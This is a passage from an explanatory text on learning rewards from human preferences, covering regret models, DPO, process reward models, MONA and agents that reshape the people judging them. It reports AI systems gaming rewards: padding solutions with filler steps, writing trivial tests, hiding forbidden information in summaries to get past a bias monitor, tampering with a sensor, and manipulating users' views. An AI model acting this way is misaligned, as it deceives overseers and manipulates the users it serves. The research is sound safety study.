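Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real choices better by asking online workers to compare short stretches of driving by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these rules and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs. The test was demanding for the regret account because bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was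 often hard to find.

After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. On choices held back for testing, the average error was 0.57 for the regret account, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret account therefore gave a typical choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward. Regret is the better account, but it still predicts individual choices poorly. Some of the error is unavoidable, because people could answer "same" and neither account allows for ties.

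The workers considered more than the rewards within a stretch. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, they tended to prefer the stretch that improved the van's position more.

The researchers also trained reward models on these choices. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret account led to near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward account. With about 180 or more, both always did. Summed reward did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. With the first batch alone, it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

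These workers had learned the van's rewards and practised the task, which probably helped them judge how good a position was. People judging an unfamiliar robot may not look as far ahead. Summed reward also remains popular for practical reasons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which explores how to get people to choose as a program assumes they do, notes that summed reward is simpler to use and that much research builds on it. *SP3O* (2026) takes a middle course, using a form of action value without all of the regret account's assumptions.

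### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the program's formula is based on summed rewards, the formula can still fit their choices. The learned numbers are then estimates of optimal advantage, which the program wrongly uses as rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

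The mistake does no harm if the estimates are exact. No action is better than the best one, so optimal advantage is never positive, and the best action in every state scores exactly 0. An agent that collects these scores can never total more than 0, and it can always get 0 by taking the best action each time. Every state therefore has a value of 0, which gives:

Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

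The discount factor no longer matters. A myopic agent and a planner choose the same actions, and no loop has a positive total.

Real estimates contain errors. If the program has added the same amount, c, to the score of every step, choices between stretches of equal length can't reveal that error. The same is true of the comparisons that Ji and Chen made from trainers' scores.

In the earlier example of the dog on two tiles, each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Once the dog has stopped dawdling, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. These are the optimal advantages because the dog is then following the best policy.

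| Step | Exact scores | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Away from the door | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Away and back | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The loop's total reward is −2 + 2c, which is positive once c exceeds 1. Longer loops have the same threshold, because the error in effect turns the penalty of 1 per step into a reward of c − 1. With c = 1.5, a planner will pace forever, but a myopic agent will still walk through the door, because a step towards it scores higher than a step away in every column.

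A negative error can make a planner end the task too soon, even at the wrong ending, as all-negative feedback does.

### Testing the mistake and its remedies

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 grids of at most ten squares, using simulated people who judged by regret. In 60 of the grids the best policy was to finish, and in the other 30 it was to keep going forever. They estimated the optimal advantages 1,080 times under various conditions, and each time compared a planner with an agent that took the highest-scoring action.

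The two agents did equally well in all but 75 cases. In 73 of these, the total reward for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. The planner never finished when this total was positive and always finished when it was negative, whether or not that suited the task. In the other two cases, both agents did almost perfectly. Planning over the mistaken reward was therefore usually harmless in these tiny grids, but a larger task has many more loops.

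One remedy is to subtract the top score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores 0 again. When the researchers did this in the 90 grids, the planner and the myopic agent performed identically. But they don't recommend it, because it could change the best policy if people had judged by adding up rewards. A designer who is sure that people judge by regret can more simply take the highest-scoring action and skip the planning.

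Another remedy is to let recorded stretches run past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. A three-step stretch that reaches the door on its first step then has one real step and two empty ones. Adding c to the reward for every real step adds c to this stretch's total but 3c to the total of one that never reaches the door, so comparing the two can reveal the error. In 30 mostly larger grids, this brought the top scores closer to 0, but not to 0. Planners did poorly without the extra steps, but adding the steps brought their performance much closer to that of the myopic agents.

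The mistaken reward can also speed up learning. Q-learning learned faster from estimated optimal advantages than from the task's true rewards, because each score already reflected an action's later consequences. A myopic agent that uses the same scores can skip this learning.

But myopia works here only because the simulated people judged by regret. If real people judge by adding up rewards instead, every step in the dog's task scores −1, so a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another, and only a planner could find the door.

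### Learning a policy directly

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret account and remove both the reward model and the planning. Their method, CPL, relies on a result about agents that maximise reward while keeping their behaviour somewhat random. For the best policy of this kind:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(s, a)

An action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy, with a constant α that sets how much reward the agent gets for randomness. The program can therefore use its own policy's probabilities in the preference formula instead of scores.

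Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the two actions in one stretch, and 0.25 to each of the two actions in another. Multiplying the probabilities within each stretch gives 0.25 and 0.0625. With α = 1 and no discounting, the formula gives a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 80 per cent, that a person will prefer the first stretch. If the person prefers the second, training makes the actions in that stretch more likely relative to those in the first.

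CPL uses supervised learning, as TAMER does, but it learns from whole stretches of behaviour. It also prevents the constant error, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the program can't raise them all together.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. The simulated people again judged by regret, but compared stretches of 64 steps. The main method tested against CPL, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then plans over it. When the programs were given the exact positions of objects and few comparisons per stretch, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and many comparisons per stretch, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one, but with few comparisons the two methods were about equal. CPL also trained about 1.6 times as fast.

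CPL's results with real people's choices were mixed. The researchers used four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 human choices each. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three sets but much lower on the fourth (48.3 against 71.6). The researchers suspect that the choices in the fourth set didn't reflect regret, because one person had made them all by following rules planned in advance. CPL also has to assume a value for people's own discount factor, which would be hard to find out in practice.

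### One response, one score

Developers of chat models apply the same preference formula to a simpler task. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response one score. The chat model then answers a prompt from a dataset and receives a score for its response, which doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

This training is myopic across a conversation but not within a response. The model chooses the *tokens* (words or parts of words) of a response one at a time, and the reward comes only after the last one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually set γ to 1 for these steps, so that the score counts fully for every token. The next response in the conversation doesn't affect the score, as if γ were 0 between turns.

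The arrangement also makes the constant error harmless. Each prompt gets one response and each response gets one score, so adding c to every score gives the model the same extra reward whatever it writes and however long the response is. A model may still learn to write at length if its reward model scores long responses higher, which is a common bias, but a myopic agent would learn this too.

Knox and colleagues argue that if the scores are rewards, setting γ to 0 between turns is hard to justify, because reward in a conversation should add up over its turns. The raters' choices don't reveal the right γ, since the total reward of a single step is the same at any γ. But if raters judge by regret, the scores are optimal advantages, which already account for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The program is the same in both cases, but the explanation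 of why it works is different.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also holds that people compare a response with better ones they can imagine, and bases a training method on this idea.

This would explain why one-step training works so well, but only if raters think about how the conversation will continue. The evidence for regret comes from a task with a van on a grid, where people could see the destination, but a rater comparing two replies can't see what the user will ask next. The rater may choose a confident, complete answer over a short question that would have led to a better answer one turn later. A myopic chat model would then learn not to ask such questions.

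### What direct preference optimisation changes

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, trains the chat model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. In standard training, the model seeks high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting version, π₀. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x, a response y and a reward r, the best policy under this rule is:

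π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt. The rest of each response's score depends only on how much more or less likely the model has become to write it. Suppose the model is now twice as likely as its starting version to write the preferred response, and half as likely to write the other. With β = 0.5, the preference formula gives the preferred response a probability of 67 per cent. Training raises this probability by widening the gap between the two scores.

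DPO changes how the model learns, but not how many future steps it takes into account. Hejna and colleagues showed that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the two stretches of behaviour being compared are each one step long and start in the same state.

In its basic form, DPO doesn't have the model write new responses during training, so the model can't discover ones that exploit a reward model's mistakes. But it learns only from existing responses, many of which other models wrote. DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected one's falls further, which may make the model more likely to write something no rater has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reinforcement learning does slightly better in most comparisons, while DPO remains popular because it is simple.

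### Training over whole conversations

Training on one response at a time is still the dominant form of learning from human feedback for chat models, according to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). When developers use longer conversations, they often split them into separate prompts, each containing the earlier turns as fixed text. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that even in data for judging whole conversations, the two conversations in a comparison mostly differ only in their final turn, which makes it hard for a reward model to learn what makes a whole conversation good.

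*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses comparisons of entire conversations, since the effect of an early reply may not be obvious until later. Comparing entire conversations also makes it less important whether raters add up rewards or judge by regret, because the two accounts agree, apart from differences due to luck, when both stretches start in the same state and run to the end. But the program then has to work out which replies were responsible for the result. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes several versions of DPO that work on whole conversations.

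Other researchers score every reply and train the model on the average score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) does this with ratings of the assistant's replies to simulated users. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far.

If scores are averaged instead of summed, high scores alone don't reward prolonging every conversation, because adding c to every score raises the average by c at any length. Averaging could still favour ending a conversation early if later replies tend to score lower.

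Training an agent to plan further ahead doesn't correct a faulty reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, models trained over several turns learned some of the same tricks as models trained on single responses, such as asking several questions at once.

A model that learns from single responses can start from real conversations, but training over several turns usually requires a simulated user to answer the model's new replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training with a simulated user consistently matched or beat single-response training only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like.

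*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* instead trains a model to predict how real users will behave at several points in the future. Training a chat model on any one of these predictions alone made it worse in predictable ways. Combining several produced a chat model that kept more users coming back in a live test, although people may return for reasons other than how much it helps them.

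## What happens when language models are rewarded over several steps?

A chat model that gets one score per response can't raise its total by prolonging the task. But developers who train models to reason or use tools often score every step, such as each line of a mathematical argument. Training a model to maximize the sum of these scores can reward it for adding steps, much as the dog on the two tiles is rewarded for pacing. Some training methods, including Google DeepMind's MONA, remove this incentive by crediting each step only with its own score and not with rewards from later steps.

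### When every step adds to the total

The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a program that takes a problem and an unfinished solution and estimates whether the latest step is correct. These models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether their scores also make good rewards for training.

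Before this training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a difficult mathematics test. Rewarding it only for correct final answers raised this to 30.6 per cent. When the reward also included the sum of the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems and got worse after that.

The model had learned to write more steps. One solution to a question about a number sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. Later steps contained only a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Because no score was below zero, each of these steps still added to the total, which reached 146. In Gao and colleagues' settings, a correct answer earned 5 and a step earned up to 1, so six high-scoring filler steps earned more than solving the problem.

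Unlike the dog, a growing text never returns to exactly the same state. But if the reward model gives a repeated step a similar positive score each time, repeating that step has the same effect as a positive circuit. The discount factor γ is usually 1 within a response, so only the length limit stops the total reward from growing.

### A solution in four steps

Suppose a model solves an equation in four steps. A process reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. A second language model, the *prover*, also tries to finish the solution from each point, with a 20 per cent chance of success at the start.

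| Step | Score | Prover's chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Solve it | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| State the answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The designer can combine these numbers in several ways. The next table shows the reward the model would get for this solution, for the same solution with three extra restatements of the problem, and for restating the problem once and stopping. It leaves out any reward for a correct answer.

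| Rule | Four steps | Three extra restatements | Restating and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Averaging step scores rewards models both for adding easy steps and for leaving out hard ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports both problems. When the average made up 40 per cent of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share of correct ones. When a different method divided the scores by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step.

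Gao and colleagues proposed Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

Extra steps can no longer add to the total. But as with other all-negative feedback, the model can avoid every penalty by stopping early, so training must also reward the correct answer.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets nothing, and the one before it keeps its full score. If r₁, r₂, … are the scores and there are K steps, the total from step k onwards is:

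(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_{K−1} = rₖ

With Delta, the later step scores cancel, so each step gets credit only for its own score, as it would at γ = 0. The model still gets a reward at the end for a correct answer, and every earlier step shares the credit for that reward. Delta therefore uses the step scores myopically while still training the model to plan for a correct answer.

The small model solved 30.3 per cent of the MATH problems with Clip alone, 30.7 per cent with Delta alone, and 31.4 per cent with both. These results are far better than with summed scores, but at best slightly better than the 30.6 per cent it solved without any step scores. The gain was slightly larger when the researchers sampled the model's answers at random instead of always taking its most probable words (28.2 per cent against 27.1).

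### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) value a solution by its lowest step score. The worst step and all the steps before it get this score as their return, and the steps after it get a return of zero. The idea comes from how developers use process reward models to choose between finished solutions, where one bad step is enough to ruin an argument.

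Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with an average of 39.5 per cent on five mathematics tests. When it was trained on summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average had fallen to about 30 per cent. The model had learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it, because descriptions scored well, while attempts at a solution could contain mistakes and score below zero.

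Using the lowest step score raised the average to 49.3 per cent, about the same as the 48.3 per cent from rewarding only correct answers. Training with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the training problems.

This rule can reward a model for doing very little, as the last column of the table suggests. After about 270 updates without any answer checks, the model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to leave the answer blank. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it evaluated each step without information about whether more steps would follow. The 49.3 per cent came from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't show what happens if training continues.

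### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward a step for how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer, which is the step's advantage under the prover's policy. In the four-step example, restating the problem gets no reward, however often the model does it, because it brings the prover no closer to the answer. The changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so the prover's chance of success works like Ng, Harada and Russell's potential.

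The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because a prover that fails from almost everywhere, or succeeds from almost everywhere, cannot distinguish a good step from a useless one. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of success before a step and 20 per cent after it. If the prover is the same model with K attempts at each problem, and succeeds when any attempt is correct, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the chance for a single attempt. With four attempts, the step raises the prover's chance from 34 to 59 per cent, but with 32 attempts it raises it only from 97 to 99.9 per cent.

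In training, each step gets credit for the final answer and for its own progress, but not for the progress of later steps. Like Delta, this method uses step scores myopically while planning for the outcome. The researchers tested it on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both became over 7 per cent more accurate than with rewards for the outcome alone, and learned about six times as fast. The best prover for both was a version of the smaller model, although the models in training soon surpassed it at mathematics.

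When Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the prover's chance of success after each step, rather than the change in that chance, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to get the problem wrong. This happened because training samples only a few steps at a time, and a positive score makes a sampled step more likely even if it achieved nothing. In theory, both rewards should favor the same step, because all possible next steps start from the same chance of success. The program already credited each step only with its own score, so making the model more short-sighted would not have helped.

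### Loops in newer agents

Agents that use tools have similar problems. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose step scores kept rising after 30 updates while its results got worse. It still called tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit. The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for one trained only on results, so the step scores helped a little at most, and only because the researchers removed them in time.

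Other developers penalise repetition directly. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same one, so the researchers made the scoring program check for repeats. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 from the reward if a model repeats itself without reaching the correct answer. Such penalties work only against tricks that the designer has thought of or noticed.

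The closest match to the pacing dog comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), in which language models moved a boat around a small track drawn in text characters. The models were rewarded for crossing arrows in the right direction, while a hidden score measured whether the boat was completing laps. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over a single arrow. They earned about 22 points of reward, but their hidden score was close to 0, whereas completing laps would have given about 50. GPT-5-mini fell into a similar loop without any training on the task.

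Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a lap. But a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did complete laps and earned only 24 points of reward, with a hidden score of 48. Laps therefore earned hardly more reward than the loop, so more exploration might not have been enough. In two other tasks, the researchers tried a training method that assigns credit more precisely to individual steps. Such a method can't credit a step that the model never takes, and it made no difference.

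### Approval instead of future reward

Repetition is easy for a person to spot, but cheating is harder to detect when an early step changes how a later one is judged. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents can do this. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary and neither is enough without the other.

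Their method, MONA, replaces later reward with an overseer's approval of the current action. The overseer supplies the foresight, as COACH's trainers did.

The researchers prove a theorem about the resulting incentives, using diagrams with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects all later states and their rewards:

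aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

When the rewards from all steps count, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In MONA, the only paths that count are aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward and aᵢ → sᵢ → approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later reward, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

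MONA's performance depends on the approval the agent receives. If approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the agent's objective becomes Q\*, and its behaviour is optimal. If approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Overseers who can accurately predict their own results can therefore train an agent that performs better than they do.

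### A model that writes its own tests

The main experiment used programming problems. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the problem well. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used exactly the same scores. The only difference was how they assigned credit to the test-writing step:

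- Ordinary training: 0.1 × rating of the tests + score of the code
- MONA: 0.1 × rating of the tests

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it usually repeated one test and wrote code that always gave the same answer. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. In training runs with ten different random seeds, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

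The ordinary model also received step-by-step ratings, so these were not enough to prevent cheating. It cheated because the score for its code also rewarded it for choosing easy tests. But the ratings ignored coverage, so MONA did not reward thorough tests either. The MONA model's tests probably stayed varied because the original model already wrote fairly sensible ones. A model that initially wrote worse tests might have needed an overseer who also checked coverage.

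Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers made the task artificially difficult to leave room for improvement. They told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this may have changed what it tried during training.

In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but didn't keep it up, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, but the result also shows that an agent may not learn a multi-step hack even when it has an incentive to.

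### Longer horizons and unreliable approval

In a simpler experiment, an agent on a small grid could earn extra reward by interfering with the sensor that monitored its task. Farquhar and colleagues varied the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximised reward. Unlike a discount factor, a horizon gives full weight to rewards within it and none to later rewards. MONA has a horizon of one step.

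With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of one did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents hacked the sensor from more starting positions. The horizon could be longer and still be safe when the hack took more steps to set up, but this is little help to a designer who doesn't know which hacks are possible or how many steps they take.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. The agent also needed a longer horizon when the researchers removed approval altogether. However, it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval, because random errors can happen to favour a step towards the hack.

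These tests favored MONA because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. Real overseers have no such policy, and their mistakes are rarely random. For example, a person who doesn't understand a sensor will misjudge the same actions every time.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less rewarding. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path, for a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-horizon agent could also happen to take the first step of a hack because that step looks good in itself.

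### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer could try to save effort by letting the agent carry out its plan and then approving the actions that led to a good result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on a model that summarised loan applications while a monitor checked for bias, then made decisions from its summaries. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide forbidden information in the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this.

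They then changed how MONA calculated approval. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that didn't learn, let that copy make the decision, and used the decision's score as approval for the summary. The hidden information returned because, although training still looked only one step ahead, approval now included the future reward that MONA had removed. A summary earned more approval if its tone led the other copy to the decision that scored best.

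Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The safest approach is for overseers to predict how useful an action would be if they had to finish the task themselves, but the agent can then learn only plans that its overseers could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do better to judge how useful the action would be to the agent, without seeing what it does next. Overseers could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice a hidden message in an action, expect it to work and bid up the action's approval without telling anyone. Approval depends most on outcomes when overseers wait for the final reward and assign it to each earlier action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

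By this standard, many step scores for mathematics already depend on outcomes. To train their process reward model, Gao and colleagues had a language model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. Relying on outcomes does less harm in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the designer mostly wants a correct one. It would be riskier for a task whose results are easy to fake.

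### Does myopic training produce a myopic model?

MONA resembles the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would approve of most, instead of working out how to achieve a goal. Farquhar and colleagues say their form of approval has a similar aim, and they define it formally and test it.

Richard Ngo questioned the value of this kind of training in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). His concern, as Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, is that a model may learn to optimise for something by itself, whatever its training is meant to reward. Their own theory shows why this is possible. If approval reflects an action's true long-term value, a model must predict distant consequences to know what its overseer will approve of. It would then have the skills for long-term planning and could use them for another purpose.

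Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes the training incentive to learn multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt them. If developers give a model a lasting character, it might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. They reply that a plan the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval and usually reduces the agent's reward, so training should not reinforce it.

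One of their experiments supports this reply. They took a grid agent that always hacked the sensor and trained it with MONA, after which it did the task as intended. So MONA can remove an established hack as well as avoid teaching one. But this agent was a small network with nothing resembling a character, and it didn't know it was being trained. A language model that hid its plans during training would be a much harder test.

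The dispute also depends on how good the overseer is. With a perfect reward and perfect approval, ordinary training and MONA would lead to equally good behaviour, and the extra work of giving approval would be wasted. When the overseer makes mistakes, ordinary training can find a sequence of actions that exploits several of them together, while MONA rewards the agent only for exploiting mistakes about its current action.

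### Single-step hacks and lost strategies

A model may need only one step to hack its reward. In the programming experiment, a model trained with MONA could still have written code that recognised the ten tests and returned the expected answer to each. Flattery is another example.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. Within about 50 updates, its reward was close to 0.9. Its true score, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the problems and to 0 after two. This was a single-step hack: each problem needed only one response, so there was no later reward for MONA to remove. They instead restricted training to the kinds of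 change seen in a short period of training on clean examples, which kept the true score above 0.5 after two passes.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, as long as each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. But the designer decides what counts as a step. If a coding agent writes a whole program in one step, it can hide a complicated trick there, and MONA offers no protection. Making every line a separate step gives the overseer far more to judge, and the purpose of a single line may be hard to see.

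Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Missing the move would have had no compensating benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. In a task with an imperfect reward, a strange move that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to catch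 them all.

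## Can planning give an agent a reason to change the person who judges it?

An agent that plans for later scores has a reason to change its judge whenever the changed judge would score it higher. A myopic agent has no such reason, because it doesn't take those later scores into account. Even with myopic training, developers who keep whichever system scores best can unintentionally bring the incentive back, and a chatbot can exploit a user's liking for agreement in a single reply.

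### Two replies to a business plan

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan and rates each of its replies from 1 to 10. If the chatbot points out a flaw in the plan, the user gives both that reply and the next one a 7. If the chatbot says that anyone who criticises the plan is jealous, the user finds this odd and gives the reply a 5, but becomes less critical and gives the next reply a 10.

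| First reply | Rating now | Next rating | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.5 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Blames jealous critics | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

Blaming the critics loses the agent 2 points now and gains it 3 a turn later, so it raises the agent's discounted total when 3γ > 2, or when γ is above about 0.67. If the conversation never ended and the user stayed uncritical, the gain would be 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3γ / (1 − γ), which is more than 2 when γ is above 0.4.

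The remedies for positive circuits don't help here, because both conversations have two turns and no loop. Averaging the ratings instead of adding them still favours blaming the critics, 7.5 to 7. Trainers' standards also change on their own, but this agent gets higher ratings from the change.

### Which version of the person counts?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the idea and scores the first theory −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will leave him alone if it looks one step ahead and convert him if it looks three ahead.

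A more general proof covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can permanently switch the person from one to the other and nothing happens by chance. If switching earns the system a higher average score in the long run, it will always switch the person once its planning horizon is long enough. A large penalty at the start only makes the required horizon longer.

The incentive isn't always harmful, since the same mathematics could describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired client until the client feels energetic. The numbers don't measure whether the change is good for the person, and the person's opinion depends on when someone asks, as with Bob, who would forbid conspiracy theories before his conversion and demand them afterwards.

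Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. Each either rewards unwanted influence in some situations or is too cautious to be useful. Using only the person's initial preferences fails in their example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that served his initial wish would keep pushing him to write. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer its action to having no system, so in Bob's case it does nothing.

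### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had tested this kind of incentive on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each user saw ten feeds in a row and picked one item from each. The users tended to adopt tastes that they expected future feeds to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable, so a recommender could earn more engagement by leading users towards those tastes.

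The researchers trained one recommender at γ = 0 and another at γ = 0.99. They measured engagement by the users' current tastes, then rescored the same choices by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with random feeds. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise all three measures together.

| Measure | Myopic | Planning | Myopic, all three measures | Planning, all three measures |
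|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random feeds | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Planning did harm when the recommender's goal ignored changes in users. The planning recommender earned the most engagement, but judged by their original tastes, its users gained nothing from what they chose. The myopic recommender moved users towards the same tastes, though less strongly. Planning helped when the goal took changes in users into account. With all three measures as its goal, the planning recommender had the highest total, 16.05 against 12.90 for the myopic one.

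The simulation can't show how often real recommenders change their users, because Carroll and colleagues built it so that a planner would gain by doing so. A real company also couldn't observe what its users would have liked without its product, but when the researchers estimated this from simulated users' past choices, the estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly.

### Chatbots trained on user ratings

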